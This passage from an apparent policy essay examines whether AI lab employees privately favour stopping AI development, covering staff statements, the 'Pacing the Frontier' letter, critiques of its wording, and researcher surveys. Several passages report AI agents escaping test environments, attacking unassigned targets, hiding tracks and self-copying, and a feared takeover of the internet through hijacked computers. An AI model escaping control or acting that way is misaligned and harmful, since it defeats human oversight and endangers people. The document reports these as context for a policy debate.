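Coxon gave up his job, said he was leaving the industry, and had no idea what he would do next. Anthropic didn't force any of this on him, and its chief executive said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The resignation therefore can't show what would have happened if Coxon had published the same posts and kept working there.

### Employees who spoke and stayed

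Colleagues who kept their jobs provide better evidence on that question. Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for an industry slowdown, on the same day that OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Later that month Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, released video testimonials from current and former researchers on frominside.ai.

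| Speaker | Employer | What the speaker said publicly | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki | OpenAI | No laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed | Constantin |
| Aidan Clark, vice president of research | OpenAI | Is asking himself for the first time whether things are moving too fast, and is "honestly not sure" | Slashdot |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent; the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Stanciuc |
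| Drake Thomas, safety researcher | Anthropic | Would give up his equity for a 1 percent better chance of surviving | Slashdot |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" | The Jerusalem Post |
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, alignment engineer | OpenAI | Laboratories should take careful steps but are racing each other "kind of blindfolded" | The Jerusalem Post |

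These reports mention no penalty for any of the six employees, none of whom asked for a halt. Pachocki came closest by asking for a slower pace. Nanda's estimate is also consistent with his 2025 view that staff could already say a fair amount about the danger. By late 2026, then, employees could say under their own names that their industry might kill everyone. Few had added that it should shut down, so the consequences of saying so are still largely unknown.

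Anthropic had tolerated blunt estimates of AI risk before. In a November 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy to join the company. He also estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future.

Staff also face pressures outside their contracts. In the videos, employees said that laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, found before she left in 2024 that the company was becoming more siloed and that it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction. If she is right, some people who keep quiet to protect their influence have less influence than they think.

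Employees' influence may be shrinking. A researcher who had recently left a leading company told CNN that staff would lose bargaining power once models could do their jobs equally well. This weakens the case for staying quiet now to save influence for later. Researchers who expect AI to take over much of their work within a few years should speak while their employers still need them.

### The chief executives in September

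Amodei published his call for pacing four days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for the change: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's escaped agents had shown how a group of models could attack targets that nobody had assigned. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

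His plan begins with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to accept them regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement that includes authoritarian states. Altman and Musk accepted the proposal for embedded evaluators. Amodei thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

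In 2025 Soares predicted that if many researchers said they would rather everyone stopped, the heads of laboratories might find it easier to say so themselves. In 2026 the July staff letter, covered by ABC11 in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), came first. Pachocki, Clark and Coxon followed, and then Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis. The order fits both his prediction and Granovetter's account of people who wait for others to go first. But they had all also seen the July escape and the faster progress that Amodei described, and either could have moved each of them independently. Soares wanted executives to ask the world to shut their companies down, and none of these executives did.

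Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, thought the companies were exaggerating how much they depended on one another. He thought their version of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot", and that people doing something very dangerous should simply slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models that September, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one.

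### What staff said without their names

The clearest reports of insiders who want to stop come from anonymous sources. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could ever be safe to release, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought training should stop. According to Faisal's (2026) summary in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...*, staff were considering whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

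OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make the model safe.

The anonymous sources had more reason to be frank than the named employees, because their employers could not easily punish people they could not identify. The sources may also have wanted to influence an argument inside their companies. Two dozen people can describe a debate accurately without knowing how many of their thousands of colleagues are on each side. An employee who wants her own company to stop training may still oppose a worldwide ban, or favour one only if China joins.

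CNN's anonymous sources were less specific. One staff member said fear of what AI could do to humanity kept them awake at night. The researcher who had recently left a company said a majority of people in the community would see some chance of AI killing everyone. That is consistent with the estimate from Nanda, who opposed campaigning for a ban.

### Accusations of too much alarm and too little

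Employees who speak about the danger risk being accused of marketing. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that he was both optimistic and afraid, and compared AI systems to mysterious creatures. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, in this case supposedly by frightening states into passing laws that small rivals could not afford to follow.

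Jack Clark had expressed fear without asking for a halt, so even a moderate statement can bring a hostile response from the government. Sacks also directed the accusation at the whole company. Nanda had worried about this kind of trouble, in which one person's words cause problems for an employer and it then trusts its safety staff less.

Commercial interest is a fair reason to examine a chief executive's warnings. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Commercial interest explains employees' warnings less well. Coxon gave up his job before the listing, and Thomas, who wrote that he and his colleagues were "actually just f**king scared", would lose money if his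 warnings led to a halt. Acting against their own interests is evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong about the danger.

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, made the opposite complaint earlier in 2026, that Anthropic's public messages were far too reassuring. When a defender pointed out that Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, Bensinger replied that Amodei gave the number only when an interviewer asked for it, and that few people outside the field would know what the phrase meant. He proposed judging a company by the average of its statements, weighted by how visible it tries to make each one. By this standard, a cheerful product launch counts for much more than a frightening paragraph deep in a long essay.

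Bensinger saw an "egregious candor gap" between Anthropic's typical statements and the most alarming passages of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published in January 2026. He saw another gap between that essay and what some safety researchers write. He quoted Greenblatt, who wished that Amodei would distinguish between what a reasonable government should do and what he recommends given limited political will. Greenblatt guessed that Amodei would think very strong government action justified if the will existed. If the guess is right, Amodei was advocating a second-best policy without disclosing the one he preferred.

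The defender's strongest reply was that Anthropic's leaders don't believe the situation is hopeless, so the company doesn't say it is. Bensinger answered that he had never asked them to say so, and that a company can think it might succeed and still tell people plainly how dangerous the attempt is. He also apologised for phrasing his original criticism sloppily and for appearing to criticise everyone at Open Philanthropy. His weighted average is hard to calculate, but it reflects the same problem as the 2023 argument over ARC Evals' page, where candid statements existed but most readers were unlikely to find them.

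Amodei's two pacing essays closed some of this gap by putting the need to slow down in the title. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was still frustrated that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's follow-up essay asserted that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs, without really arguing for it.

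Admitting the danger may also frighten people without making them safer. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, titled his response to Coxon and Amodei *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026). That is a plausible prediction, but it counts against candor only if the anxiety is out of proportion to the danger or leads to bad policy. Soares wants officials to be more alarmed because he thinks they will then make better decisions. A company that hopes its openness will calm the public has more reason to worry about this. Gardels also called a prudent pause welcome, and he recalled an interview in which Eric Schmidt, who had already left Google after serving as its chief executive, said that people should unplug AI agents once they begin communicating in ways humans can't understand.

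## How joint statements are worded and who signs them

An employee who signs a joint statement takes less risk than one who speaks alone, because a company can't easily punish hundreds of people for signing the same text, but she gives up control of the wording. Everyone has to accept the whole text, so organisers who want more signatures usually have to remove whatever some people dispute. A joint statement therefore shows what its signatories could agree to say, which may be much less than many of them believe.

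Since 2023, four joint statements have struck different balances between how much they say and how broad a group signs them. The Future of Life Institute published two of them, a letter calling for a six-month pause and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for superintelligence to be prohibited. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence. *Pacing the Frontier* is a July 2026 letter from laboratory staff.

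| Statement | Request | Mention of extinction | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Not by name | 31,810 people |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority, with no particular policy | Yes, as the subject of the sentence | Researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
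| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Only in the introduction, at the end of a list of concerns | 71,390 people, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for international work on tools to pace automated AI development | No | 1,324 company employees by 2 August |

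The totals aren't comparable, because anyone could sign the two Future of Life Institute statements.

### Three statements before 2026

The pause letter made a precise request, but many of its supporters wanted something else. Fortune (2023) listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Connor Leahy among more than 1,100 early signatories. Leahy, who accused others that October of hiding their wish for a stop, had signed a request for a six-month pause. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), explaining that it was not proposing to halt all AI research or withdraw existing products, and warning that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

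Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who considered it dangerous. Many of them had signed the letter, but nobody argued for a simple pause of fixed length. Some wanted to pause just before dangerous systems arrived, some until a regulator was ready, and others wanted a total stop or no pause at all. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page now lists 31,810 signatures on the pause letter, which is better evidence of worry about AI than of support for a six-month pause.

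The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did executives from Microsoft and Google but not Meta, according to the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*. Its value depended on who signed it, and the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says staff confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact.

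Because the sentence recommended no policy, the head of a laboratory could sign it without changing anything at work. A policymaker later told a campaigner for a ban that it did not clearly show that experts wanted international cooperation. The campaigner added that readers could take it as a request for more research funding, but he still thought it was probably the most effective single sentence for talking to people about the danger.

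The signatories of the 2025 statement were politically mixed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Hinton among them. Tegmark personally offered the statement to the chief executives of all the American frontier companies, but none signed.

Tegmark meant the 2025 statement partly to exclude some people. He thinks the AI safety community has split between people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race at all. Members of both groups had signed the extinction sentence, so officials could not tell them apart, and he wanted the new statement to make the division visible. He left the terms loosely defined because he thought lawyers and legislators should settle the details once there was political will for a ban.

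Company leaders were willing to sign a statement that mentioned extinction if it asked for no particular policy, but they would not sign a call for a prohibition. In 2026 they and their staff signed a policy request that did not mention extinction.

### What the July 2026 statement asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Its signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities will then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but don't ask anyone to slow down now.

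Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Because their employers supported the request, employees of the two companies probably risked little by signing it.

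The companies supported several causes that week. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI on a Friday behind a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download. The following Tuesday, their employees asked for a way to control the speed of AI development. The two causes are in tension because developers can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, but a company could still endorse both.

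The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* uses the number of signatories on launch day, 28 July. An early copy of the site lists 1,171. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company. Amodei, Pachocki, Hubinger, Carlsmith and Nanda also signed, as did Coxon, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

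The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on launch day. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 (almost a quarter) were anonymous. Dozens of these were Anthropic employees, although their chief executive had signed publicly. They may have been more afraid of reporters or online abuse than of their managers, but the number suggests that some employees would rather not put their names to even a mild request. The signatories also include recruiters, sales staff and a content producer, so the total is a count of insiders rather than experts.

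Andrew Trask, founder of the nonprofit OpenMined, estimated that evening what share of each company's staff had signed. He searched the website for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's employee count on LinkedIn. This gave 546 of 5,567 people at Anthropic (9.8 percent), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 of 10,219 at Google (1.9 percent), or about 4 percent across the three. Mowshowitz reproduced the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and noted that a much larger share of the best-known people had signed.

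These percentages are rough, because a text search can also count comments that mention a company and not everyone keeps their LinkedIn page up to date. The Google figure compares signatories from Google Cloud and other divisions, as well as DeepMind, with a headcount of 10,219, which is plausible for Google DeepMind but far too low for Google. DeepMind's own share is therefore probably lower than 1.9 percent. The estimate also covers a single day and doesn't show whether the other 96 percent disagreed, had not yet heard of the letter, or preferred not to sign.

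### Soares's objections and Mowshowitz's defence

Soares went through the text clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He objected most to the opening, where the signatories write that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz also thought the opening was the weakest sentence and was sad that it was not stronger.

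Soares and Mowshowitz disagreed about the phrase "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that the public would take it to mean recent incidents in which models had broken out of test environments, while signatories would take it to mean AI that hides its tracks, copies itself, improves itself and eventually displaces humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible but thought the organisers were right to make it so, because people who disagreed about the size of the danger, or about whether the time to act had come, could all support preparing to act.

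| Wording | Soares | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| "To realize AI's potential" | Assumes that AI is a good thing needing a little extra care | The criticism is too harsh, though "potential upside" would have been better |
| Buying time to "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight" | Neither would restrain a superintelligence, and mentioning them makes the problem seem manageable | Both are necessary, and people can learn later that they aren't sufficient |
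| "Building on work already underway" | Pretends that somebody has the situation under control | Connects the request to existing policy so that the White House will accept it |
| "Pace" | A weasel word | A strong choice, because it avoids the associations of "pause" and "shutdown" |

Soares proposed rewording the clause on buying time to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated AI research accelerates out of control. He argued that signatories could accept the stronger verb because "may need" already kept them from committing themselves. Mowshowitz strongly preferred this version but thought that "stop" would have lost many signatories. He considered the published text to be on the Pareto frontier, meaning that any stronger wording would have lost signatures.

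Neither man could test that claim, since the organisers never offered staff two versions. The organisers could have published a second, stronger sentence that signatories could also sign if they chose. This would have kept the broad coalition and shown how many of its members accepted the word "stop".

Vague wording has two effects that should be judged separately. It can let people who disagree sign the same request, which won't mislead a reader who understands how joint letters work. It can also make officials think that signatories are less frightened than they are, which is Soares's main complaint. The request does not seem to depend on that mistake, because officials who learned how frightened some signatories were would have more reason to grant it.

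Several readers thought the statement asked for more than it did. ABC7 Los Angeles ran a CNN report under a headline saying that employees were "calling for a slowdown". Sanders, whose August letter Mowshowitz reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, told the company heads that their own scientists had called for "a pause button" and demanded that the companies pause immediately. In September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) took up the phrase "pace the frontier" and called on the laboratories to immediately establish a jointly negotiated pacing framework that outside parties could verify. These readers exaggerated the request, while Soares worried that people would underestimate the danger, so both misreadings could occur together. But Sanders also quoted the clause about AI outrunning human control, which Soares had called "solid".

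### What signatories added in their own names

Seventy signatories had added public comments by the end of launch day, and some of the comments were much blunter than the shared text. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them is "an insane and suicidal thing to do". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. An anonymous Google employee wanted their children to be able to live full lives instead of being "wiped out".

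Leo Gao called the race between companies "deadly" and wrote that nobody would stop alone. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, went further. He thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development", and that it was prudent to make either possible on short notice. He was not saying he wanted a ban now, but he used the phrase under his name and his employer's, on the same website as a statement that avoids the word "pause".

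Other signatories opposed stopping or doubted that slowing was wise:

- Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and promised to fight any pause that lasted forever.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but called having the option to slow down "a no-brainer".
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis.
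- Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors continued.
- Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to direct more of their effort to safety research, without reducing the pace of research and development.

Even people who liked the word "pace" used it differently. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Gao wanted to slow the race that was already happening. An official who read only the statement could not tell which view was typical. Peter Wildeford, by then head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That description fits Ball's view better than Gao's or Carroll's, though none of the three was necessarily asking for an immediate pause.

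Drake Thomas of Anthropic estimated a roughly 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse, and stressed that the number was very approximate. He agreed with Soares that avoiding catastrophe was a more urgent reason to slow down than realising AI's potential. He still endorsed the statement as written and thought it was close to the best that such a broad group could produce. He published his estimate separately, so anyone who looked him up could find his view.

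The comments have a limited audience, but journalists read them. Two days after the launch, Axios quoted Gao and his colleague Alex Zhao as signatories who "went further". Only about 6 percent of the signatories had commented on launch day, and people with strong feelings are more likely to comment, so the comments show that signatories hold a wide range of views but not how common each view is.

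### Whether the companies were asking for rules that suit them

Critics quickly accused the industry of acting in its own interest. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarised the charges as regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. It said all these criticisms had merit, but called it encouraging that the fight was happening at all.

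Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, made the last charge forcefully in September. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down themselves and stop asking for anything in return, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wanted liability for harmful products to restrain developers, and opposed requiring them to get government approval. A few days later, he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

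The July statement gives these critics some support. It placed no immediate burden on the companies, one of which had helped to word it, and its signatories asked the government to do the work. But they did not request a licensing system or any other specific rule, so a company could gain little from the text. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed and said he was firmly opposed to regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller company, signed partly because he feared that tools invented during a crisis would concentrate power in a few hands.

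It is less clear whether the companies could have acted alone. Several signatories pointed out that antitrust law makes it difficult for competitors to agree to slow down, so the companies had at least one real reason to ask for government help. Irving thought the situation had become so dangerous that it was rational for any single company to stop, and that one company stopping would make it easier for others to follow. If he is right, the statement overstated how much competition constrains the companies. Mowshowitz wasn't yet persuaded, but was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

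A reader of Mowshowitz's post had a different reason to doubt that *Pacing the Frontier* would work. The reader argued that employees' letters succeed when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. This statement instead puts pressure on a government that was reluctant to share control of important decisions with international bodies.

### Why people who wanted a ban declined to sign

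In 2025 a small group of campaigners privately circulated a one-sentence statement supporting a ban on superintelligence. The statement followed the view that a participant had volunteered under Bagiński and Buteau's post. The organisers sent it to people who had done alignment research, mostly outside the frontier companies. Some agreed with a ban but declined to sign, and the organisers published their reasons along with the organisers' own answers.

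| Reason for declining | The organisers' answer |
|---|---|
| I have already said this publicly | Your signature would still help, because officials and the public won't piece together expert opinion from forum posts |
| I would word it differently | Nearly everyone would, and you can publish your own version as well |
| It leaves out the issue I care about most | Each addition makes the text less acceptable to somebody else |
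| I can assess facts, but policy is a different matter | Policymakers need clear signals from experts, and staying out is not neutral |
| I would not support a permanent ban | No ban is permanent, and the statement doesn't ask for one |
| It has no mechanism for lifting the ban | Scientific agreement and public support would lead people to lift it, though possibly later than they should |
| I don't want to expose myself | Say who else, or how many others, would have to sign first |
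| We should save our political capital for a crisis | People respond well to a crisis only if somebody has prepared them for it |

The organisers conceded one objection almost completely. They wrote that someone who agrees with the core of a statement but thinks it misrepresents her views has a good reason not to sign. They asked only that she consider whether the difference matters more than letting the public know that many experts want a ban. They also thought a flawed approximation of her views was acceptable if it contained nothing she believed false.

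Someone who wants a ban only under narrow conditions but signs an unqualified call for one may mislead officials into thinking she wants more than she does. A supporter of scaling policies who lets people think he wants less than he does makes the opposite mistake. The organisers suggested that such signatories publish their reservations separately, which would help only those who read them.

The question about a person's own public record is harder to avoid. The organisers asked people who had already written in favour of a ban whether they would want their names removed if someone compiled a list of supporters from public posts. Those who would not had little reason to withhold a signature.

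Some replies supported changing the text. One reader noted that some people do want a permanent ban, and suggested the phrase "some form of global ban or pause", which covers both positions. Another said the organisers seemed to have written a sentence and then asked researchers to sign it, when they should have first asked researchers what they would sign. Scientific bodies often produce position statements this way, with authors revising the draft until nobody has a major objection.

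A respondent agreed and thought that the Center for AI Safety had done this in 2023, but also saw a case for organisers keeping the text fixed and persuading people to say publicly what they already support privately. Signatories who help with drafting get a text they can defend, but each of them can remove something. Altman's account of OpenAI's role in the July statement suggests how far this can go. A fixed text keeps its content but may attract few names, and the campaigners hoped for between 100 and 300.

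### Tegmark's conditional signatures

Some people who agreed with the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would not sign it. An employee of one of the top companies told Tegmark that he would have signed but feared it would hurt his career. Tegmark publicly invited anyone in that position to email him a promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues also did. They could choose five, ten or any number that made them comfortable.

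Conditional pledges like Tegmark's offer can work because they address the fear of being the first among one's colleagues to speak out. The anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* protect people permanently, but their colleagues never learn who agrees with them. Under Tegmark's scheme the names eventually become public, but employees have to trust a campaigner to keep them secret until then.

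As in Granovetter's model, one person can decide the outcome. If eleven employees of a company will each sign only if ten others do, all eleven can sign together. If only ten employees come forward with that condition, none of them signs, and nobody from the company appears on the public list.

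## Surveys of what researchers and the public believe

People who would never sign a public statement may still answer an anonymous survey, so surveys are the most direct way to find out whether those who stay silent in public want to stop AI development. This works only if respondents can choose "stop" separately from "slow down", and few surveys have offered that choice.

In the survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The total combines both groups, so the share who wanted to stop could be small or large. If the total were 52 percent, for example, 50 percent might want to slow down and 2 percent to stop, or 12 percent might want to slow down and 40 percent to stop. Only the second split would support Leahy and Gabe's claim that many people privately want a halt. A wish to slow down was not a secret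 by then, since the heads of the main laboratories had publicly called for a slower pace in September.

### What researchers say about pace

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The team asked them which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's long-term future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. About 35 percent preferred a slower pace and 27 percent the current one, according to The Decoder. Another 15.6 percent wanted progress to be much faster, three times as many as wanted it much slower.

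Leahy and Gabe published their accusation the same month. The survey question didn't offer stopping as an option, but a researcher who wanted a halt would presumably have picked "much slower", and only about 5 percent did. Respondents also didn't have to worry that rivals would overtake whoever slowed down. This is fairly good evidence that most of the field did not secretly want to stop AI development in 2023. It doesn't refute Leahy and Gabe, who were writing about people in AI safety, a small part of the field.

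University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent agreed. People can reject maximum speed without wanting a halt, as Amodei does. In the same survey, 51 percent thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI. Someone who believes that may see no point in a question about stopping, even if she would prefer that the world stop.

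### Fear of AI and support for a halt

Surveys of researchers cover the danger of AI much more than what to do about it. The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly bad and permanent outcome, at 5 percent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. But 68 percent thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and respondents were split over how fast AI should progress. Many researchers therefore saw a serious risk of catastrophe and still didn't want progress to slow, so a high estimate of the danger is poor evidence that someone secretly wants to stop AI.

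Some researchers think the survey exaggerates the fear. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part because of the framing. Some questions told respondents to assume that developers would eventually build a machine that could outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that everyone who finished the survey had answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. Three of the four wordings the group used produced a median of 5 percent and the other produced 10 percent, so the estimate doesn't depend on a single phrase. Her reply doesn't address people who, like Dietterich, decided not to answer.

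The UCL team asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3 percent of the 3,718 who answered mentioned a threat to human existence, and that the share was about the same in universities and industry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry more about disinformation. The similar shares also give no sign that commercial researchers are hiding more fear than academics, although "industry" includes thousands of companies that build nothing close to the frontier.

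By contrast, Alex Turner, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind until June 2026, wrote that "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone", according to Common Dreams. He was probably thinking largely of safety researchers at a few companies, whereas UCL surveyed the whole field, so both accounts could be accurate.

### Safety researchers and laboratory staff

These two groups are the ones accused of secretly supporting a stop, and the evidence about them comes from much smaller samples. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe risks from AI, but they disagreed about how to govern it. The interviewers chose people for their expertise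 and the diversity of their views, so the result can't be generalized to laboratory staff as a whole. The disagreement is still informative because it arose among people who mostly agreed about the danger.

Leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a questionnaire around a summit in February 2026. It covered the risk of extinction, how soon AGI would arrive and how the field should divide its resources. The published results include only the 59 respondents who let the organisers share their answers.

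*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a survey, but laboratory employees might not trust one like it to keep their answers secret, since many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names.

Pollsters use list experiments for this problem. Half the employees would see four ordinary statements about AI policy and report only how many they agreed with. The other half would see the same four plus "every country should halt frontier AI development". If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30 percent would support a halt, but not even the pollster could tell which employees did. The method needs many participants. With 1,000 employees, the margin of error on that estimate could easily be 12 percentage points either way.

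The forum post *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* shows how finely survey questions can distinguish between positions. Its options include pausing now in one country, pausing now if the whole world does, pausing only after a major disaster, making progress very slow through heavy regulation, shutting AI down for decades, and never building AGI. Supporters of any of the first four could truthfully say they favour "slowing or stopping", but only the last two come close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2023.

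### What researchers think their colleagues want

If many researchers want a halt but each thinks that few others do, their silence misleads other researchers as well as officials. To measure this misperception, a survey must ask respondents whether they favour a halt and what percentage of their colleagues they think favour one. If 40 percent favoured a halt and the average guess was 10 percent, the gap would be 30 points.

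Social scientists have measured such gaps on other subjects. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found in 2022 that between 66 and 80 percent of Americans supported various major climate policies, while Americans on average guessed that only 37 to 43 percent did. Some of that error may come from not knowing people in other parts of the country, and AI researchers presumably know their colleagues better. But the students Braghieri studied misjudged how their classmates adjusted the opinions they expressed.

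The UCL and AI Impacts figures on pace show what researchers wanted, not what they thought others wanted. Participants in the dispute seem not to have cited any measurement of the gap between the two on stopping AI. They rely instead on impressions, such as Soares and Nanda's shared guess that very few laboratory employees would call for a shutdown. That guess was about willingness to speak, which could be much lower than private support.

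Researchers could also misunderstand why their colleagues are pessimistic. Some people expect disaster because they think the world cannot prevent it, and others because they think it could but won't. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, listeners may assume the first reason when most pessimists mean the second. They would then give up on a halt that many pessimists think possible. This is a conjecture, but a survey could test it by asking people to estimate the danger both with and without a worldwide halt, much as Greenblatt did for himself in 2023.

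Publishing the results would matter as much as collecting them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A published survey can create common knowledge without revealing any individual's views, so no researcher has to be the first to speak publicly. It would also correct campaigners if it showed that few of their colleagues agree with them.

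### Public opinion and the fear of alienating people

In a September poll reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, which is the usual argument against slowing down.

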